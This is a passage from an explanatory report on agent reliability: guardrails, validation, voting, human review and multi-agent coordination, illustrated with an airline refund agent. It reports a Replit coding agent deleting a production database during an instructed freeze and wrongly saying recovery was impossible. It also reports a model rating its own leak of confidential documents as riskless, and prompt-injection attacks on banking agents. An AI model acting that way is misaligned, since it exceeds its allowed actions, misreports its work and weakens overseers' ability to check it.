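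They also classified 126 requirements from three benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 74 percent of them, mostly with simple checks on a tool's inputs. The rest included requirements about tone, not inventing information, and terms that need interpretation. For example, one airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't easily determine what counts as asking. A developer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but then the agent couldn't compensate a customer who asked for "something for the trouble".

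### GuardianAgentBench

Most of these tests use research code, but *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, three frameworks on which companies build working agents. Its 580 scenarios cover six areas, including customer service, email and finance. In about a third of the scenarios, the tools return errors, incomplete data or misleading content. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about three quarters of all the scenarios.

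The researchers built three guardrails and tested them on LlamaIndex only. Before each tool call, the guardrails check whether its inputs are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needed, and whether the call is relevant. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and up to two more attempts. If those also fail, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

| Claude Opus 4.5 on LlamaIndex | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
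|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that failed originally | 151 failures | 121 failures |
| Scenarios that succeeded originally | 429 successes | 427 successes |

With the guardrails, overall success rose from 74 to 79 percent, and they blocked only two runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points and Opus 4.5's by 0.4, but slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's. All six models scored higher with the guardrails than with the instructions.

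These figures count failed tasks, so they don't show how many policy violations the guardrails prevented. All three checks run on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and offer no guarantee. The same model helped write the scenarios and graded the results. This may exaggerate the gain, because an agent that revises its plan until Sonnet 4.5 approves it is fitting the plan to the model that will grade the result. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three frameworks.

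Strong models failed mainly by omitting a necessary tool call, which accounted for about 57 percent of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures. A rule that can only reject calls can't prevent these omissions. Here the guardrails performed some of the validation.

### False alarms over many calls

A false alarm is a correct or permitted action that a guardrail wrongly stops. A rate that looks negligible for one call can disrupt a large share of jobs. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 2 percent of permitted calls, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a job of 20 calls is

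1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

So the guardrail interrupts a third of the jobs in which the agent did nothing wrong. A routine refund needs only three tool calls, so the rate falls to 6 percent, or about 12 of the airline's 200 requests a day.

Anthropic designed its classifier around this problem. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of permitted actions in 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Used alone, it would interrupt 83 percent of 20-call jobs. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flags, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of permitted actions. At that rate, they would interrupt 8 percent of 20-call jobs and 55 percent of 200-call jobs. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6 percent to 17 percent on the 52 real cases.

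Most alarms can be false even when a guardrail is quite accurate. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 calls, a classifier with Anthropic's error rates would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous calls and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. Staff who review the alarms could easily get used to approving the stopped calls without checking them.

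A false alarm may delay an agent by only a few seconds if the agent receives a reason for the block and finds another way to proceed. Anthropic's system lets the agent continue after a block, but hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Rules in code produce false alarms too. One of the gates that Reddy and colleagues examined was meant to stop agents from charging the wrong price for bags. Of the 42 calls it blocked, 40 were correct. A customer who retried the same legitimate request would be refused every time, but the mistake is easy to find and correct once someone audits the blocks.

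### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live production database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and instructed the agent not to proceed without his approval.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presented them as his claims, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent later generated a confession that it had panicked. A model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, so the confession is poor evidence of the cause.

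By the definition above, no guardrail failed, because the freeze was only an instruction, and apparently nothing except the model enforced it. The agent still had the access it needed to delete live data, and Masad replied to complaints about the freeze by saying that Replit was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

Masad also announced automatic separation of development and production databases. An agent without access to the production database can't delete production data, however it interprets its instructions. Separation helps only during development, so deploying new code to the production system needs its own limits.

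The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's documentation already described how to return a project and its database to an earlier state. A backup isn't a guardrail because it doesn't prevent damage, but it helped Lemkin more than the freeze did.

The industry does not always use "guardrail" this way. IT Brew's *Agentic AI* quotes a manager at Rubrik, a cybersecurity company, who argued that even the best guardrails would not have helped in cases such as an agent erasing an entire environment. He meant safeguards on conversation, and he attributed the failures to tools and configuration. If guardrails are defined by enforcement, a limit on the tools themselves also counts as one.

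### Actions nobody foresaw

People can write guardrails only against the harms they think of. A developer who forbids deleting a table may not think to forbid overwriting every row in it, and an agent can combine its tools in more ways than anyone will list.

Permission lists address part of this problem by denying any action that isn't explicitly permitted, so the developer has to foresee only what the agent needs. If someone adds a tool for transferring loyalty points, the agent can't use it until somebody writes a permission. AWS explains that Cedar, the rule language in Amazon's product, works this way, and that a rule forbidding an action overrides one permitting it. *ActGov* (2026) applies the same default to each task. It grants the fewest permissions the task requires, checks each call against further rules, and runs an action only if it passes both checks.

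However, the system also refuses useful actions that nobody foresaw. Yu and colleagues tested a gate on simulated banking tasks, some of which planted hostile instructions in what the agent read. The gate allowed payments only to recipients whom the customer had named or paid before. The attacks succeeded in 46.5 percent of cases without the gate and in none with it, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the fall could be due to chance, but the researchers did identify useful actions that the gate had blocked. For example, it refused to pay a legitimate bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill itself. Progent, an earlier system that writes a new set of permissions for each task, lowered success on the ordinary tasks to 62.5 percent.

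Denying by default also doesn't prevent harmful uses of a permitted tool. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test set in which every violation involves a permitted tool, so a guard has to examine the inputs and the circumstances. A guard model trained on such cases cut successful attacks by 40 to 44 percent compared with putting the policy in the prompt, and it refused fewer legitimate requests.

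People also loosen permission lists that get in their way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules letting it run shell commands without asking. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Claude Code's newer mode ignores these broad rules, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

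## Validation: checking work before it counts

Validation means checking whether an output or action is correct before it takes effect or counts as done. A guardrail can stop a forbidden refund without anyone knowing the correct amount. The airline's $500 limit blocks a $620 refund that a customer is entitled to, but allows the agent to pay $140 to a customer who is owed $240. To catch the $140 error, the airline needs a way to work out the correct amount, or at least to recognize an incorrect one.

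### What each method rests on

| Method | What it rests on | A refund error it can catch | One it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | A specification of valid output | An amount written in words | A well-formed wrong amount |
| Executable test | Cases with known answers | A fare calculator that gets a test booking wrong | A fare rule no test covers |
| Comparison with the resulting record | The database after the action | A cancellation that went through without its payment | A cancellation that should not have happened |
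| Voting | Agreement among repeated attempts | An arithmetic slip in one attempt of five | A misreading that most attempts share |
| Review by a model | That model's judgement | A promise the policy doesn't support | A misreading both models share |
| Review by a person | Knowledge and attention | An odd case with no written rule | Anything the reviewer skims |

Format checks, tests and record comparisons run in ordinary code, so they take little compute and are repeatable, but they cover only what somebody has specified. Voting and review can handle questions without a written answer, such as whether a message promises too much, but they rely on judgement, which can be wrong in the same way as the work under review.

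A record comparison happens after the action, so it can't prevent a wrong payment. It can only keep the agent from reporting an unfinished job as done. It also needs an expected result that doesn't come from the agent. In the logged $104 refund, the agent intended the wrong result and the database matched it exactly, so comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake.

### Catch rates and false alarms

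Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and 40 of them are wrong. A check catches 75 percent of the wrong ones and flags 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The error rate among passed actions is 10 out of 922, or 1.1 percent, down from 4 percent, but staff have to review the other 78 actions, 48 of which are false alarms. If each review takes five minutes, they spend six and a half hours stopping 30 errors, or 13 minutes per error. That is probably worthwhile for refunds but not for questions about cabin baggage.

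When the agent improves, staff spend more time on each error the check catches. If only 4 actions in 1,000 are wrong, the same check catches 3 of them and still flags about 50 correct ones, so staff spend almost an hour and a half per error caught. An airline that replaces its model should measure its checks again, even if the new model is better.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

An airline might add a second check to catch what the first one missed. How much it helps depends on this product:

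chance both miss = (chance the first misses) × (chance the second misses, given that the first did)

If two checks each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses are independent, 4 percent of errors get past both (0.20 × 0.20). But if the second check misses half of what the first one missed, 10 percent get past both (0.20 × 0.50). Four of the 40 wrong actions would then get through, instead of one or two.

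The second check misses 20 percent overall in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference. The airline has to run both checks on the same wrong actions and count the ones that pass both. It should also count false alarms, because two checks that each flag 5 percent of correct actions will together flag almost 10 percent if their false alarms are independent.

Language models that act as judges often make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs with a known preferred answer. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8 percent, that means when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time.

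To express this overlap as a number of judges, Hossain and colleagues used a standard formula for the effective size of a group:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. A panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21. That makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree. The three frontier models had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

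Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. In the newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as models from one company (0.42 and 0.40). Frontier models were much less correlated with small open ones, but a mixed panel of 11 was right on only 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier models alone, presumably because the more independent judges were also much weaker.

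Even different kinds of judges can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, including Jev, the cautious one in Demir's legal test. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, so passing work from one kind of judge to the other gained little. These studies tested judges on answers and written work, not agents' actions, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller for refunds.

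### A model reviewing its own work

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation has a further problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to patch software bugs and then rate whether the patches were correct. They used the software's tests to establish which patches worked, and varied where the rating took place: in the same response as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the user's message included the patch.

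A working patch received a higher rating than a broken one 99 percent of the time in the new conversation, 92 percent in a later turn and 89 percent in the same response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for broken patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

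The bias depended mostly on whether the work appeared in the conversation as the model's own output. Telling a model that it had written the work did not by itself cause the bias, and giving it more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. This suggests that a simple precaution is to send the proposed refund to a new context along with the policy and the booking record. Developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of other people's work may also overestimate how well it will judge its own. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed.

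A new context doesn't give the model new knowledge. If it misreads the 24-hour rule when it proposes a refund, it may well misread the rule again when it reviews one.

### AgentFixer and IBM's CUGA

Checks can also help developers find out why an agent fails. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tools that IBM Research built to do this. IBM Research applied them to CUGA, IBM's business agent system, which has eight cooperating agents.

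AgentFixer has 15 validators. Three check an agent's input against the format and instructions in its prompt, and three check its output the same way. Four examine the prompt itself for contradictions, examples that don't match the task, missing edge cases and gaps in what the examples cover. Two look for strange characters and runaway repetition, one checks the syntax of Python code, one looks for facts that changed between input and output, and one compares the agent's stated reasoning with what it did. The paper lists four of the 15 as running in ordinary code and the other 11 as relying on a language model. Two other tools look for the root cause of a failure, one using the raw output of each call and the other using the validators' reports.

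The paper's best-known figure is that parsing problems made up nearly 38 percent of observed task failures in production. Parsing is the step where software turns a model's text into structured data, and it fails if a bracket or a required field is missing. An agent can decide correctly to refund $240 and still fail because it put the amount in a field with the wrong name. The finding matters because format checks are the easiest kind of validation to run. However, Mulian and colleagues don't report how many failures they counted or over what period, so readers can't check the figure. They also attribute it in one place to production agent systems in general and in another to CUGA.

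On 24 tasks from the AppWorld benchmark, which simulates everyday apps, CUGA solved 14 with GPT-4o, 10 with Mistral Medium and 8 with Llama 4 Maverick. The team then ran the validators on records of those runs, which held over 1,800 usable model calls. Detection rates ranged from 64 to 88 percent, but many of the flagged problems caused no failure because the models often worked around them. A developer looking for patterns can tolerate this, but a check this sensitive would stop most of an agent's work if it could block.

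The validators did help locate faults. In one case they traced a failure to a field named "applications" instead of "available_apps". The team also gave a model the record of a successful run alongside that of a failed one. Across 26 such pairs, the model's explanation of the failure was better than with the failed run alone in 12 cases and similar in 14, though the researchers made the comparison themselves.

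They then rewrote CUGA's prompts, with clearer formats, consistent names and examples that matched the instructions. They did not rerun AppWorld to measure the effect. They measured it on 204 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, all involving the code-hosting site GitLab:

| Success on WebArena GitLab tasks (%) | Average, before | Average, after | At least one of three runs, before | At least one of three runs, after |
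|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 45 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32 | 35 | 38 | 46 |
| Mistral Medium | 30 | 34 | 35 | 42 |

Average success rose by 3 to 4 points. The chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts rose more, but that is weak evidence of dependability. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o gained 10 tasks and lost 1, Llama gained 12 and lost 4, and Mistral gained 8 and lost 2. The changes for Llama and Mistral are small enough that they could be due to chance.

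Here, people improved the prompts after reading the diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the validators would stop if they ran while the agent was working. The team also added a parser that tries several ways to repair malformed output. They report that it made parsing more dependable, but give no figure for production or for either benchmark.

### Voting among repeated attempts

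In voting, a system runs the same step several times and takes the most common answer. Each run must only propose an action, because executing a refund five times would pay the customer five times. The appeal of voting goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains, if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

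Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, build a whole design on this idea. Their system breaks a task into small steps and makes five attempts at each, using different models. It groups answers with the same meaning and, when no answer has enough support, adds attempts up to a total of 13. If each attempt is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that most of *n* attempts are wrong is

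*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With a 5 percent error rate, five attempts bring the error down to 0.12 percent.

The paper claims 3.4 errors per million actions in financial, customer support and contract work, which is the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing. Its appendix derives this figure from the formula, not from a count of errors. But 3.4 is only the target rate, and the formula actually gives about 1 error per million for 13 attempts. Establishing a rate of 3.4 per million by testing, with 95 percent confidence, would have required about 880,000 actions in a row without an error.

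Independence is the larger problem. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of about 0.4 between attempts by the same model and 0.08 between different families of models. They also give a formula for correlated errors, which supposes that in a fraction *ρ* of cases all the attempts succeed or fail together:

(1 − *ρ*) × *P* + *ρ* × *p*

With *ρ* at 0.08 and *p* at 5 percent, the error rate is 0.4 percent, or 4,000 errors per million. That is about 12 times lower than the rate for one attempt, but over a thousand times higher than the claimed rate. The paper states that the design could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 and still meet the standard, but its formula, solved correctly for 13 attempts, gives a limit of about 0.00005.

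The stopping rule is another weakness. As written, the system accepts an answer once it has 60 percent of the votes, so a wrong answer with three votes out of five wins without further attempts. The paper's worked cases depart from this rule, with the system adding attempts after splits of 3 to 2 and even 4 to 1.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the limit with a model of dependent votes, in which nine workers share a state that is either normal or confusing. Suppose 2 percent of an airline's refund requests involve a confusing fare rule that each attempt gets wrong 80 percent of the time, and each attempt gets 3.5 percent of the other requests wrong. A single attempt is then wrong on about 5 percent of all requests. A vote of nine almost eliminates errors on the ordinary requests but is wrong on 98 percent of the confusing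 ones. The overall error rate falls to 2 percent, and adding more attempts doesn't lower it further.

Real votes show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model answered 98.4 percent of the questions correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model at 90.5 percent. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The comparison makes voting look a little worse than it is, because nobody knows beforehand which model will be best, and weaker models had an equal vote.

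Voting still works well against random errors. In one of the invoice cases that Patel and colleagues describe, one attempt out of five added up a column incorrectly and the other four outvoted it. Disagreement can also show which cases a person should review. In another case, the attempts split 3 to 2 over how serious a security report was, which led to a human review. An airline could likewise send split decisions to staff, as long as it didn't treat unanimous ones as proof.

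### How much work a person has to review

Many designs leave the hardest decisions to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, from the AI company Scale AI, offer a way to calculate how many decisions that has to be. An agent finishes each case and states its confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts the answer, and otherwise a person reviews it. The reliability of agent and reviewers together is

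*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of hospital records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each system, they used half the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review, with a safety margin. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability reached the target.

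| Target: 76% reliability | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success that still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human work. Sonnet 5's confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are right, so the answers it keeps instead of sending to a person are right about 84 percent of the time. Better discrimination can therefore reduce human work, but some recent models in the Princeton tests got worse on this measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that qualified sent every case to a person.

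Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of cases right, rather than having clinicians review them. This assumption also caps the reliability of the whole system at 90 percent. To reach a target of 85 percent, every system had to send more than 90 percent of its cases to a person, leaving the agents very few to decide alone. The assumption may also be generous, because reviewers receive the cases in which the agent was least confident, and those may be hard for people too. A hospital could measure its own reviewers' accuracy and use the bottom row of the table to see whether it is high enough.

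### How developers review agents' work

The number *h* depends on what reviewers do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large company. The developers controlled their agents by setting limits before starting, working out a plan with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents run, partly because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly.

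Most of the discussion was about reviewing the result, where the developers took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, even though agents sometimes write the tests too, and the same misunderstanding of a requirement can end up in both the code and the tests. Others skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence if the agents make the same errors.

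The developers took these shortcuts because code they hadn't written was slow to read, agents produced a great deal of it, and each correction could change other parts, so they had to start the review again. Some refused to compromise on important systems, and one approved every line. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors got past any of these habits, and 17 interviews can't show how common the habits are. But the interviews do cast doubt on treating reviewers' success rate as fixed, since it probably falls as the review queue grows.

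The airline's staff would face similar pressures when they approve refunds above $500. If they see only the agent's summary that the customer is owed $620, they can check little more than whether it makes sense. Showing them the booking, the fare rule and the calculation gives them a chance to find an error.

### When correctness shows only months later

All these methods work best when someone can tell whether an answer is right soon after the agent gives it, which isn't always possible. Suppose the airline's agent also decides whether to refund customers who report an unauthorized booking, and the airline learns of fraudulent claims about 90 days later. At 200 claims a day, the agent will have decided 18,000 of them before the first results arrive.

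READY chooses its threshold using cases with known answers. This suits audits of old hospital records, because the records already show what happened in the 48 hours after the scan. If an agent instead advised whether to order a scan, the hospital would have to wait for outcomes, and some would never be clear.

In the meantime, the airline can judge the agent's decisions by what was knowable at the time, checking whether it read the right records, applied the current rule and asked for the required evidence. It can also have experienced staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's answers. Both methods can find careless decisions, but a careful decision can still turn out wrong, and staff may believe the same false stories as the agent.

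By the time the results arrive, the airline may have changed the model or the prompt, so the results may not apply to the current agent. Storing the version of each with every decision shows which results still apply. The results are also incomplete, because the airline eventually learns of fraudulent claims that the agent paid but may never learn of honest claims that it refused. To find those, the airline would have to pay a small random sample of the claims that the agent wanted to refuse, and accept that some of the money will go to fraudsters.

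## Coordination: dividing work among steps and agents

Coordination means deciding which step or agent does what, in what order, with what information, and when the work ends. Order matters because, for example, a check on a refund is useless if it runs after the payment. Coordination differs from communication, which is only the exchange of messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for groups led by an orchestrator, a program or agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator coordinates when it divides the task and monitors progress, and it communicates when it exchanges findings with the other agents.

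Two agents that exchange messages can still both refund the same customer if nobody has decided which one handles payments. Even a single agent needs something to set the order of its steps.

### Fixed workflows and free planning

In a fixed workflow, a developer writes the order of the steps in code and the model handles the parts that need language or judgement. In the refund case, the agent can't pay before the customer agrees, because the program doesn't reach the payment step until then.

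With free planning, the model decides the order of the steps as it goes. If the customer decides halfway through that she would rather move her flight, a planning agent can change course, while a workflow can do so only if somebody wrote that branch.

Fixed workflows are also easier to resume after a crash. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) explain in *LogAct*, a paper from Meta, that existing products such as Temporal and Restate record the result of each step and replay the record after an interruption. The developer must define the steps in advance, along with an action that reverses each one, but an agent that plans freely has no predefined steps or reversals. The airline could compromise by letting the model plan its lookups and conversation, while code fixes the order of any steps that change a booking or move money.

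A workflow ends when its last step does, but a planning agent needs a stopping rule. Some rules test for completion, for example by requiring a cancelled booking and a payment reference. Others limit failure. In its experiments on recovering from mistakes, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ended a run when the same requirement failed in five submissions in a row. This stops a stuck agent sooner than a cap on total steps would, without cutting off one that is slow but making progress. The scaffold should report a run that hits either limit as unfinished and pass it to staff.

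### Retries that do not pay twice

Suppose the scaffold sends a $240 payment request and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The request may never have reached the payment system, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. A retry could therefore pay the customer twice, but without one she might not be paid at all.

The usual solution is to make the request idempotent, so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The scaffold attaches a key to the request, and if the payment system has already processed that key, it returns the original payment reference without paying again. The key must identify the refund and stay the same across retries, because the payment system would treat a request with a new key as a new refund.

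If the scaffold updates its working record only after paying, a crash in between leaves no trace of the payment. LogAct first writes every intended action to a durable log, and separate processes then approve it, execute it and record the result. After a crash, the one action with no recorded result is the one whose outcome is unknown. The process that executes actions reports that it has restarted rather than simply repeating that action. The model then proposes lookups to determine the outcome, and these go through the same approval as any other action. For the refund, the first lookup would query the payment system about the key.

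A machine that seems to have crashed may only have lost its connection. If a replacement takes over and the original comes back, two copies of the agent could propose the same refund. In LogAct, the replacement first writes an entry naming itself as the one in charge, and the other processes ignore anything the old copy proposes after that entry.

The evidence for this kind of recovery is a single demonstration. Balakrishnan and colleagues had an agent compute checksums, short codes for detecting changes, for about 2,000 folders of software. They repeated the job until one run was unusually slow, then stopped that run after 1,184 folders. A second agent inspected the log and output file, found that 816 folders remained, replaced the slow code and finished without redoing any work. The test was easier than recovering an interrupted payment because computing a checksum twice is harmless. The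 researchers also acknowledge that recovery based on a model's judgement can't guarantee a clean result.

### Undoing half-finished work

Some jobs fail after several steps have already succeeded. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, borrow a method from databases called the saga, which pairs each step *Tᵢ* with a compensating step *Cᵢ* that reverses its effect. If step *Tⱼ* fails, the system runs

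*Cⱼ₋₁*, *Cⱼ₋₂*, …, *C₁*

so that it reverses the most recent step first. Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with five bookings: the flight out, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, and plans again. That would be drastic if another hotel in Cologne had rooms, so a practical system should look for a substitute before it starts cancelling.

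Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. Cancelling a flight may incur a fee, and a seat released by mistake may be gone a minute later. If the airline's agent cancels a booking and the payment to the customer then fails, rebooking the seat is a poor remedy because the customer wanted to cancel. The agent should keep trying to pay, or hand the payment to staff.

Chang and Geng tested their system on four planning problems. These involved schedules, not live booking systems, so the tests don't show whether the compensating steps would leave real reservations in order.

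Files are easier to restore than bookings. AgentRewind saves the agent's context and its working folder together before each decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point, and the software restores both and adds a note on what went wrong. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 82 engineering assignments that they had adapted from existing benchmarks, and then removed one feature at a time:

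| GPT-5.4 on the 82 assignments | Success |
|---|---|
| Full rewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| No rewind; the agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Restores both, but adds no note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context alone was much worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent then works from a record that no longer matches its files. Full rewind helped less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhuang and colleagues did not build, raising success from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. In their own benchmark, the agent is also told which requirement failed after each submission, and agents rarely get such clear feedback in real work.

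AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *L3M* (2026) describes another rewind system with the same restriction. That system can restore files but can't undo a web request that has left the machine, so it limits such actions in advance. Nearly every important action a refund agent takes is a call to an outside service. Rewinding could even cause a double payment, because if the agent goes back to a point before it paid, its context no longer contains the payment, as in the last row of the table. An idempotent payment request would still protect the airline from paying twice.

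### Four ways to organize a group

Suppose a storm ruins a family's trip, and they claim for flights on three airlines, a hotel and a hire car. An airline could give each of the five parts to a different agent. Kim and colleagues define four ways to organize such a group:

- In an independent group, each agent works alone, and software joins the five results without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns the parts, reviews what comes back and may ask for more work.
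- In a decentralised group, the agents all exchange messages with one another and debate in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator, and the workers can also exchange some messages directly.

The number of connections between agents depends on how they are organized. An orchestrator with five workers has five connections, whereas five agents that all talk to each other have ten, and ten such agents have 45. An agent can leave out or misread a fact at any connection.

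### Five agents with a 10 percent error rate

Suppose each of the five agents gets its part of the claim wrong 10 percent of the time, and one wrong amount spoils the total. If the errors are independent and nobody checks them, the chance of a wrong total is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Now add an orchestrator that catches and repairs 80 percent of the errors. Each part is then wrong only 2 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.20), and the chance of a wrong total falls to

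1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

The calculation assumes that the orchestrator is equally good at catching every kind of error, never damages a correct part and makes no mistakes of its own. The last assumption matters most. If the orchestrator misunderstands 5 percent of claims and gives all five agents the wrong instructions, the failure rate rises from 9.6 to about 14 percent.

Shared errors weaken a vote, but here they would reduce the number of claims with wrong totals. If all five agents always erred on the same claims, only 10 percent of totals would be wrong, even without an orchestrator. However, an orchestrator built on the same model might miss those errors too.

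The drop from 41 to 9.6 percent also comes entirely from the checking. A single agent handling all five parts would do equally well if it had the same error rate on each part and the same check afterwards. Using several agents therefore needs another justification, such as speed or a lower error rate when each agent has a smaller task.

### The Google and MIT study

Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, compared the four group structures with a single agent on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks and eight models on the other two, which makes 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Every structure had the same tools, task instructions and total computing budget, so each agent in a group had a smaller share to spend. A revised version of the paper gives these averages across all six benchmarks:

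| | Success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Three of the four structures did about as well as one agent but took three to six times as many turns. The independent groups did worse, partly because of their design. The software that joined their answers did not compare them or take a vote, so it could not remove errors.

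The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | One agent's success | Change with an independent group | Change with a centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

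The changes are relative to the single agent's score. The widely quoted 80.8 percent gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, or 28 percentage points, and the 70 percent loss on planning is a fall from 56.8 to 17.0 percent.

The run records suggest why these two tasks differ so much. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other. The planning tasks, from the PlanCraft benchmark, involve making objects in Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the group used much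 of its budget on messages.

Two of the benchmarks, one on fixing software and one on command-line work, used only 20 tasks per combination, so the margin of error for each is about 20 percentage points either way. Only the averages over eight models mean much. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models may need less help from other agents, or may cooperate better.

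### What the error figures measure

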